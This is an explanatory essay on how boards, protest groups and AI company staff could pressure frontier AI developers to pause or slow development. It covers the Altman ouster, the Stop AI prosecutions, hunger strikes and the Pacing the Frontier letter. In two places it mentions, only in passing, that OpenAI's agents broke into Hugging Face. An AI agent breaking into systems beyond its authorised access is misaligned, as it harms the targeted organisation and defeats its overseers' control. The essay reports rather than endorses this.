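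These rules determine who chooses the directors, but not who decides what to do about a dangerous model. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on a release.

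Control is simpler at the other three companies, which have no body comparable to OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but it belongs to Alphabet, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule him. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman and controls a majority of its votes, so no shareholder or director can force him to halt. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that SpaceX's share listing concentrated power with him.

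### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit board of six people controlled OpenAI. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three members were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, policy researcher Helen Toner and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI's commercial company and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board.

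On Friday 17 November, the four dismissed Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave few details. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night, the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group.

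On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft had assured the employees that there would be jobs for all of them. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

The board conceded on Tuesday night, and Altman returned as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. Microsoft later received a non-voting seat. In March 2024, an independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about safety, had led to the dismissal, and Altman rejoined the board.

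OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss one chief executive and appoint two more, but they couldn't make anyone work for them. Microsoft couldn't outvote the board, but it could offer almost the entire staff the same work elsewhere, so the employees' threat to leave was credible and easy to carry out. The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86bn.

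The review suggests that the episode was not about safety, so it is weak evidence of how staff would respond to a safety halt. The board also never explained itself well enough to show whether they would have accepted a better reason. The episode is better evidence that a board that orders a halt can fail if its researchers and main backer would rather continue and have somewhere to do so. Persuading the directors is therefore only part of a campaign's job. A halt that covered every major company would at least leave the researchers with fewer places to go.

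Automating AI research would weaken employees' leverage. If AI systems had been doing most of OpenAI's research in 2023, the staff's threat to leave would have been much weaker, and the board might have survived it. This would help a board that wanted to halt development, provided it controlled the systems and the computers they ran on, but it would equally help a chief executive who wanted to continue against the staff's wishes.

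### Persuading a small circle

A campaign can find out whom five or ten people trust and what evidence they take seriously, which would be impossible with millions of consumers. A small group can also act quickly once it agrees. Zuckerberg, for example, could halt a training run at Meta without winning a shareholder vote.

Whether concentrated control makes a halt more likely depends partly on how persuasive the case is. Suppose campaigners have a 30% chance of persuading any given leader. The chance of a halt is then 30% if one person decides, but about 13% if a majority of seven must agree and each decides independently. If the chance of persuading each leader is 70%, a majority of the seven agrees about 87% of the time, compared with 70% for a single leader. One-person control therefore helps campaigners only if most leaders would reject their case. Anthropic's founders have worked together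 for years and probably influence one another, so the odds of persuading a majority of them may be closer to the odds of persuading one.

Belfield borrows the related idea of veto players from political science. These are people or groups who must all agree before anything changes. Employees who object to starting military work can act as veto players by refusing to do it. But once a company is training a model, halting is the change, and anyone who has to agree to it could block it. Spreading power inside a company could therefore make a dangerous project harder to stop as well as harder to start.

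Leaders who answer to few people can resist pressure for a long time. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18bn to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings, according to the Straits Times. The activists could not outvote Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. A controlling founder may also care less about the company's losses than ordinary shareholders do, which makes the threats in the cost model less effective.

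Conviction can matter more than money to the few people who control the technology. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so a fall in the share price threatens less of their personal wealth. That makes it easier for them to stop if they become convinced that continuing is too dangerous, but also to ignore a boycott if they think a less careful rival would take their place.

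Secrecy is the hardest problem for campaigners, because they cannot put pressure on a company over something they never hear about. When a training run needs hundreds of people, any of them can object or tell someone outside. Forethought points out that AI systems could carry out weapons research without any human workers who might blow the whistle. A project that broke a promised pause could be kept secret in the same way.

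Researchers may therefore do better to seek protections that will outlast their leverage than to bargain over one project at a time. One possibility is embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors working inside a company with almost as much access as an employee. The Astral Codex Ten post suggests that staff could demand a firm date for the evaluators' arrival. Evaluators would offer little protection if the chief executive could dismiss them at will, so staff would also need to settle who appoints them and what they may disclose. Staff are in a much better position to insist on those terms while the company still needs their work.

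## Marches, blockades and hunger strikes

Researchers can put pressure on an AI company by refusing to work, but most people who protest outside one don't train its models, and few buy enough from it for the loss of their business to matter. Street protest therefore has to put pressure on the company indirectly.

A march shows that many people care, and it brings their argument to staff who may partly agree with it. Protesters who block an entrance try to disrupt the company's work directly. A hunger striker doesn't interfere with that work, but hopes the company's leaders will look callous if they ignore someone starving outside their office.

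All of these tactics rely heavily on news coverage. In King and Soule's study, share prices fell more when protests received more newspaper coverage, but not when they drew bigger crowds. One person can sometimes attract as much attention as a crowd. In September 2026, a member of the British group Pull the Plug climbed onto a chair at an AI conference in London and gave a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*.

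Blocking an office door probably costs an AI company very little. If a blockade delays 1,000 employees by two hours each, and an hour of their time is worth $500, the company loses $1m. The campaign in the earlier worked example threatened losses of $3.5bn, equal to 3,500 such blockades. Staff can also work from home, and a training run in a distant data centre continues even if nobody can get into the office. A blockade is useful mostly because it shows that people will accept arrest for the cause, and because of the coverage and the trial that may follow.

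### Three groups with different demands

| Group | Demand | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| **PauseAI** | A pause in developing the most advanced AI, and tighter regulation | Lawful marches and campaigning |
| **Stop AI** | A permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | Civil disobedience, including blocking and chaining doors |
| **Stop the AI Race** | A public promise from each chief executive to pause if the others do | Marches between company offices |

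PauseAI has grown into a confederation of groups in 17 countries. It seems to recruit best after bad news about AI. Formosa Deportiva reports that weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face break-in, then reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI also organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, so the news may not explain the whole rise.

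Stop AI grew out of a disagreement with PauseAI about tactics. Guido Reichstadter, an activist who had previously protested over climate change and abortion rights, met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI. Morgan (2026) reports that both wanted to use direct action, which PauseAI does not allow, so they started their own group in 2024. Stop AI wants to ban artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people at most mental tasks) and anything more capable. A company such as Anthropic could stop its own work and lobby for a ban, but only governments could make one binding and international.

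Stop the AI Race asks each chief executive to "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if the others credibly do so too, which each could do today. When a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause, he answered "I think so". His answer doesn't commit Google DeepMind to anything, but the marchers can quote it back at the company.

During a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, Michaël Trazzi demanded a freeze on AI development, according to Financial Express. By March 2026 he wanted only the conditional promise. In July he explained the condition to the marchers: "The problem is they can't stop the race, unless other people stop." This is the coordination problem from the two-company example, and the new demand at least does not require a chief executive to stop first.

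Trazzi worries mainly about AI that can automate AI research and improve itself. He says in Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* that such systems could lead to human extinction, and that the heads of the companies themselves call the risk real.

### The marches of 2026

In February, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. Yeni Şafak reports that they wanted the chief executives of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. This demand is even easier to meet than Stop the AI Race's, because a chief executive can support a pause without promising to join one.

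The following month, nearly 200 people, by Trazzi's count, marched to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco with Stop the AI Race's demand. He called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, which shows how small earlier ones had been.

Reports differ on whether the group's July march was about the same size or twice as large. Hindustan Times reported more than 200 protesters, and Financial Express about 400. Hunter (2026) wrote only of "hundreds" in *Photos*, a picture report for the local news site Mission Local. The marchers' complaints went beyond the single demand. Some worried about rents, job cuts or damage to the environment, and one sign read "Stop slop", a complaint about low-quality AI content.

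At one point Trazzi led the crowd in chanting expletives about Altman and Amodei. The chant may have raised the marchers' spirits, but it was poorly suited to getting a promise from the two men.

Turnout was much lower at OpenAI's office on 20 October, when about two dozen people joined the walkout aimed at Congress. But KQED reports that Irreplaceable and its partner groups had organised protests across 50 American cities and college campuses, so the San Francisco crowd is a poor guide to the walkout's total size.

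In November, hundreds of people marched through London with PauseAI UK to call for a pause in advanced AI development and for tighter regulation. One marcher told reporters he wanted an immediate moratorium on training larger systems. Pull the Plug planned another London march for 5 December to demand regulation and democratic oversight of AI. The group lists misinformation, surveillance and the growth of data centres among its reasons for marching.

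These counts don't show steady growth. They come from different cities and organisers, and a reporter's estimate depends on when the reporter arrives. PauseAI's sign-up figures are better evidence that more people are joining, though signing up to volunteer online takes less effort than marching.

The companies have said very little in response. By July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had directly answered Stop the AI Race's demand. On 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, members of Stop AI sang outside the company's headquarters about not complying with the AI race. Anthropic did not immediately reply to a local radio station's request for comment, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). It is sensible for a company to stay silent if it expects a protest to end by evening, because a public reply would give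 reporters a second story.

### The blockade on Anthropic's listing day

Two rallies took place outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares started trading. Former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers attended the first, and some protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Then, at noon, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested four of them at the request of the building's owner, took them to a station and issued citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Reichstadter was among the four.

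KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) and Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) both report a crowd of more than 100. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which summarises a Guardian report, puts about three dozen people there by 11:00. Both figures may be right, since the sit-in had not started at 11:00 and Pho reports that most of the crowd had left by the time of the arrests.

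About 30 people protested outside the Nasdaq building in New York, where police detained several. The protesters wanted stricter regulation, and some were angry about AI companies' links to immigration enforcement.

The blockade's timing made sense, even though blocking a door in San Francisco could not stop investors from buying shares in New York. Reporters were already writing about Anthropic that day, and the company had warned in its own share documents that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Protesters could cite this warning and ask why the company was raising money to go faster. Reichstadter called the protest a first step towards mass collective action. Others at the two rallies hoped it would help win support from both parties in the next Congress.

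### Hunger strikes

Reichstadter sat down outside Anthropic's headquarters on 1 September 2025 with a folding chair and a chalkboard that said he was on hunger strike. He had left Stop AI in August after internal disputes, so he began the strike alone. He called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop immediately. He also wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to the technology's development, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

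Trazzi began his own strike outside Google DeepMind a few days later. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the two men, but neither company responded, according to Morgan. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes, saying his body "was beginning to shut down".

A meeting with Amodei would have taken Anthropic very little effort, so the burden of granting one does not by itself explain why the company didn't respond. It may have worried that a meeting would encourage more hunger strikes. It also had little reason to hurry, since Reichstadter's health would eventually force him to stop. Hunger strikers can increase the pressure by promising to continue for longer, but doing so puts them in more danger.

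Elliot Callender, 22, started a second hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026. He posted his first daily update on the 23rd and was on his tenth day on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). Another protester joined him by the third day, and several people skipped their Thanksgiving meal in solidarity.

Callender argues that Anthropic would get "bad press" if he had to go without food for more than 40 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. He plans to protest against OpenAI next. He has also asked Californians to call Governor Gavin Newsom and request a legislative session on recursive self-improvement.

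TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions and said he would end the strike if any one of them were met. The demands vary widely in cost. He wants Anthropic to stop working on recursive self-improvement and to stop training AI altogether. He also wants the company to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). Anthropic had just raised about $81bn from its listing, and 80% of that alone would be about $65bn. But another demand is that the company warn users directly that AI might kill everyone, which it could do with a line of text.

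Offering a choice gives Anthropic an easy way to end the strike without admitting defeat. It also makes a halt less likely, because a company that gives in will presumably pick the easiest option. A warning label could still help the campaign, since millions of customers would learn what the company thinks of its own product, but Anthropic would go on training models.

### The Stop AI prosecutions

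Stop AI's most serious legal trouble began on 22 February 2025, when members padlocked a chain across the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could continue from a public pavement a few feet away. The protesters refused to move, and the police cited them. The chain was soon removed.

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher and one of Stop AI's lead organisers, was the first of its members to stand trial in San Francisco. She faced four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026).

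Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses illegal conduct if the defendant acted to prevent a more serious harm. The defendant usually has to show that there was an emergency and no adequate legal alternative. It is difficult to show that there was no alternative when the police have just offered the protester a legal place to stand. It is also hard to explain how a locked office door would have prevented a catastrophe that might be years away.

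The defence wanted Altman to testify. In November 2025, an investigator walked on stage in San Francisco and served him with a subpoena during a public conversation with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The court quashed the subpoena the next month. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known AI researchers, did testify. This gave Stop AI at least part of what it had hoped for, because the group had wanted a jury of ordinary people to consider whether AI threatens human extinction, and Russell made that case to them.

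The jury rejected the necessity argument and convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts in June 2026. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the business interference charge because of free speech concerns, according to her lawyer in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026). Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail but would serve seven, because each day inside counts as two. She could settle her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. The court also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, which her lawyer said they would challenge.

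Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August. She is believed to be the first person jailed for a protest against AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

Other cases have moved more slowly. In February 2026, Reichstadter was awaiting trial with another Stop AI member over the protests at OpenAI. He received a new court date after his arrest outside Anthropic in November.

Kaufmyn's imprisonment attracted more attention than the trial. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend Stop AI's press conference on the first day of the trial, along with about 20 members of the group. The Guardian and news sites as far away as India covered the imprisonment. In NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, the AI researcher David Krueger suggests that she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". The comparison is generous, because Parks's arrest set off a boycott that most of Montgomery's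 Black bus passengers joined, while Stop AI still had trouble drawing a crowd to the steps of City Hall.

Before the court ordered Kaufmyn to stay away from OpenAI, she and other organisers had already begun shifting their attention from company executives to San Francisco's elected supervisors. "Really, they're the ones that need to stop those companies," she said. City supervisors probably have little power over a training run, but they are easier to reach than Altman, and Kaufmyn already knows the board's president. Stop AI still protests against AI companies, and held a sit-in at Anthropic five months after the verdict.

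### Does disruption work?

Stop AI's website claims that nonviolent movements can reach their goals quickly if enough people cooperate. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth did the best-known research on how many people are enough. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which Chenoweth wrote with Maria Stephan, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and the violent ones 26%.

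Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed when at least 3.5% of the population took an active part at its peak. Activists turned this into a rule, but in a 2020 update Chenoweth described it as a rule of thumb and identified two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain between 2011 and 2014. Most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%.

In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. The highest estimate of attendance at the July march in San Francisco is 400.

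The finding also concerns a different kind of target, because Chenoweth and Stephan studied campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory. When millions of people join such a campaign, some are likely to be relatives or friends of the soldiers and officials the ruler needs, and those soldiers and officials may stop obeying orders. A frontier developer doesn't need the public's obedience in the same way. It can continue while millions march, as long as its researchers turn up, its suppliers deliver and the government leaves it alone.

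The 3.5% rule doesn't work any better when applied to a company's staff. At OpenAI in November 2023, 3.5% of employees would have been 27 people, but more than 700 signed the letter that helped bring Altman back. The original pattern also doesn't prove that reaching 3.5% causes success, because people are more willing to join a movement that already looks likely to win.

A small group might still help by making other campaigners look reasonable. This is one form of the **radical flank effect**, which is how a movement's more extreme groups affect support for its moderate ones. Extreme groups can also reduce that support if people blame the whole movement for what they do.

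In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a movement's radical group affects support for its moderate group. They ran two online experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about both groups and supported the moderate one more when the radical one used extreme tactics, because the moderates then seemed less radical by comparison. Radical aims did not have this effect. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI may increase support for PauseAI more by chaining doors than by demanding a permanent ban.

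There is also some evidence from a real campaign. In November 2022, supporters of the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, equivalent to about 37 people in the sample. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The survey had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests, so it can't show that the protests caused the increase.

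In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its protesters blocked traffic, damaged property or did other things that seemed harmful or highly disruptive. Participants found it harder to identify with such protesters. These results are compatible with the radical flank studies, since a group can make itself unpopular while improving the image of its more moderate allies.

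The benefit depends on the public being able to tell the groups apart, which could be difficult with AI protest groups. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and in March 2026 Reichstadter walked with PauseAI members on Stop the AI Race's march. Newspapers often call all of them anti-AI protesters.

Winning public support for a moderate group is also some way from making a company halt unsafe work. A rise of two or three points could help PauseAI when it talks to politicians, but it would hardly change what a chief executive expects to lose. The effect would matter more if the company's own staff reacted the same way and began to see a conditional pause as the sensible middle position, but none of these studies tested that.

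### Violence and the Kirchner episode

In late 2025, Stop AI faced the possibility that one of its founders, Sam Kirchner, would become violent. The group had elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk less about extinction because he thought very frightened people tend to shut down. Its earlier chants had included "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". Kirchner apparently thought the group was abandoning its message, and he stormed out of a planning meeting in November.

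Kirchner later returned and asked for access to Stop AI's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner hit him several times in the head, Morgan reports. According to Hall, Kirchner also said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner apologised, but Stop AI expelled him. He then disappeared and missed a court date.

A member of Stop AI called the police to say that Kirchner might be a danger to people working at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. The group's members say they knew of no specific threat. Kirchner carried out no attack and was still missing in July 2026.

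Friends said he had been under great stress and was consumed by the thought that AI might hurt his sister. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, publicly described a mental health crisis and asked activists to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. Almost no campaigners who hold that belief become violent, but a campaign that tells its members they have only a year or two to live ought to look after them. Stop AI has since sought mentoring from members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that tries to build mutual care into its organising.

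Stop AI responded to the episode by restating its commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and said it had no affiliation with him or his organisation. PauseAI's code of conduct bans violence and requires members to obey the law. Pull the Plug, which does use direct action, also describes itself as nonviolent. At a vigil outside City Hall in December 2025, Stop AI members prayed for AI company employees and called their lives sacred.

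These commitments are morally right, and there are good practical reasons for them too. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. In 1968, violent protests probably moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. News coverage of the violence focused on crime and disorder instead of civil rights.

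In the radical flank experiments, support for the moderate group rose even though the radical group's tactics included property destruction and violence. But participants were reading about groups they had no reason to fear, and the researchers kept the moderates and radicals clearly separate. A real attack would bring police investigations and give companies an excuse to treat every critic as a security risk. PauseAI had to distance itself from Kirchner even though he had left to start a different group and had not attacked anyone at an AI company.

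AI campaigners have another reason to avoid frightening people, because the employees who would be in danger are also those most able to slow a project. Protesters want them to raise concerns, refuse work or resign. Employees are much less likely to do so if they associate the movement with threats to their colleagues, and protesters cannot talk to them outside the office during a lockdown.

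## Petitions, refusals and unions among AI company staff

Employees who object to a project can put pressure on their company without leaving it. The mildest way is a petition, which does the company no direct harm. Both managers and objectors learn from it how many people object. The number matters to objectors because someone who would join 30 colleagues in refusing work may not dare to refuse alone.

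Staff can go further than a petition by refusing to work on a project. If five of the 40 specialists a project needs refuse, their manager can probably replace them, but if 30 refuse, the project stops while the rest of the company carries on. In a sick-out, employees take sick leave at the same time, which halts more work but only briefly. Strikers stop all work and lose their pay until they return. Staff at several companies can also make the same demand together, so that no employer can say a rival would take over the work.

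### Project Maven

Google employees won the best-known of these disputes in 2018, over Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Belfield recounts that Google's involvement became public in March, and that 3,000 employees signed an open letter in April asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In October it also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Defense Department cloud contract.

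Google could grant the main demand fairly easily, because it only had to let a contract expire. Maven continued. Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, took over the work. The staff had stopped their employer's part in the programme, but they had no influence over Palantir.

Google's 2018 weapons pledge lasted less than seven years. In early 2025, Demis Hassabis and another Google executive announced a new AI policy that dropped the section ruling out harmful applications. Hassabis denied that this was a compromise to keep pursuing artificial general intelligence and cited geopolitical uncertainty. Google could drop the pledge because it had written the policy itself, and the employees of 2018 had no contract that would have let them object.

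They had also seen how tiring it was to fight one project at a time. In August 2018, two months after the Maven decision, news emerged that Google was secretly building Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Two employees who circulated a letter against it complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

### Project Nimbus and the Pentagon contract

Google had much less room to withdraw from Project Nimbus, a $1.2bn contract that it and Amazon signed in 2021 to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. HR NEWS, citing documents published by The Intercept, reports that special terms replace Google's standard terms of service. Before the bid, a Google lawyer warned that these terms would be non-negotiable and that the company would have "almost no ability to sue" over permitted uses. Another investigation found that the contract bars Google and Amazon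 from restricting how Israel uses their products.

Google says Nimbus isn't directed at sensitive military work. Employees who disagreed held sit-ins at its New York and Sunnyvale offices on 16 April 2024, and some occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Google dismissed about 28 people that week. The campaign group No Tech for Apartheid later put the total at about 50, and Google confirmed further dismissals without giving a number. The company said everyone it dismissed was directly involved in the disruption, but some of those dismissed said many of them had never entered the offices.

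Google could end its work on Maven by not renewing one customer's contract, but withdrawing from Nimbus would have meant breaking a contract with a government. The protesters' methods also differed. Some Nimbus protesters occupied an office, which gave Google grounds to dismiss them regardless of their opinions. It is therefore hard to say how much the contracts explain the different outcomes. Even so, it makes sense for staff to object before their company signs a contract.

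Early in 2026, the US government pressed Anthropic to let the military use its models without certain limits. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI then signed a joint letter opposing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their complaint that officials were trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". In April, about 600 Google employees asked their leaders to stay out of classified military work altogether. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign a deal for such work, according to a former DeepMind researcher quoted in Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Google signed one that month anyway, and OpenAI signed one too.

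The staff may have influenced the wording of Google's contract. It allows "any lawful government purpose" but restricts domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. These restrictions are close to those in the joint letter, though Anthropic had also been publicly defending similar ones. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, says Google seems to have no right to veto what the Pentagon does and little ability to see it, which would leave Google unable to enforce the restrictions.

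### Why staff had bargaining power in 2018

Belfield defines bargaining power as the ability to make the other side pay for failing to agree while avoiding the cost oneself. He applies five conditions from labour economics to AI staff, and in 2020 he thought four of them were favourable:

- **Products.** Google depended on consumers, so it had to worry about public opinion. Its services also needed constant maintenance.
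- **Technology of production.** The work required highly skilled people who were difficult to replace.
- **The labour market.** Demand for AI specialists exceeded supply, although estimates of their number ranged from 22,400 to 300,000.
- **Commitment to collective action.** Researchers attended the same few conferences, shared professional norms and were willing to leave over their principles.

The fifth condition, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers. Few technology workers belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements kept many of them quiet even after they left their jobs.

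AI systems now do part of the research, which weakens the second condition. Belfield contrasted Google with Palantir, which could ignore consumers because it relied on large clients. AI companies now sell to large clients too, including the Pentagon, so public embarrassment probably harms them less than it used to.

The workforce is also larger and less united. OpenAI had about 770 employees during the staff revolt of 2023, and LinkedIn listed more than 10,000 in July 2026. Belfield warned that a larger AI community might be less cohesive. It is already less cohesive on military work, because many DeepMind employees accept the argument that the West must defend itself against Russia and China.

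It is harder to tell whether high pay helps or hinders staff who organise. Lovely reports that top researchers can get pay packages worth up to a billion dollars, which suggests that companies still find them very hard to replace. But he thinks generous pay helped technology companies keep unions out, and employees with valuable shares have more to lose from a long dispute.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

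*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest joint statement by staff at frontier AI companies, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It says the signatories' employers believe they may be close to automating AI research. It warns that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it, so society may need "the option to buy time".

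The signatories' only request is that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask any company to stop, alone or with others. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many of them, says "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to slow down later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

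The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and counted 267 anonymous signatories, almost a quarter of the total. Signatures had risen to 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, compared the signatures on the evening of the launch with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

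| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| **All three** | **4%** | **1,095** | **26,259** |

These shares are rough, because LinkedIn counts depend on what people put in their profiles and some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind. The totals also include sales staff and recruiters, so we can't calculate from them what share of researchers signed. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and they recruited the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Hardly anyone from xAI signed.

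OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed it, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

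An employer can readily endorse a petition that asks nothing of it. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." This criticism is unfair to most of the signatories, who cannot stop a company by themselves, and even a chief executive who stopped would face rivals who carried on. But it is a reasonable challenge to Dario Amodei, whose company had said only that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did.

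The modest request also made so many signatures possible. Some signatories oppose stopping AI development, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. He signed partly because the statement would create "common knowledge", meaning that people know their colleagues are worried and that their colleagues know this too. That could make a tougher demand easier to organise later. Three people who signed at launch, Jacob Coxon, Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, had resigned by the end of October.

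### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's British employees voted to unionise in spring 2026, the first group at a frontier developer to do so. Their main concern was military use of their work. In May they asked Google to recognise the union. Among other demands, they wanted Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*).

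DeepMind's staff had reason to want a commitment more binding than a policy. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed that the military would never use DeepMind's technology and that an ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence. Lovely reports that the board met once, in 2015.

A union vote doesn't oblige a British employer to negotiate. If Google refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition. But such an order normally covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could comply without discussing weapons. British law protects strikers only if their union has held a proper ballot and the dispute is mainly about employment matters. A demand for the right to refuse a project would fit the employment requirement better than a demand for an ethics board, because it concerns what an employee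 has to do.

Liguori, an Italian research engineer, was one of the organisers. She joined DeepMind in 2023 and used AI to route electricity more efficiently through power grids. She says she learned of Nimbus when Google fired the American protesters, and at first did little more than wear a Palestine hoodie to the office. A colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons then put her in touch with the union organisers.

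Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind, helped organise a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026. The day after Google announced its Pentagon contract in April, she began what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to stop working. One engineer's absence could not disrupt DeepMind much. After she resigned, she said, "We should have gone on strike this year." Her last day was 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026).

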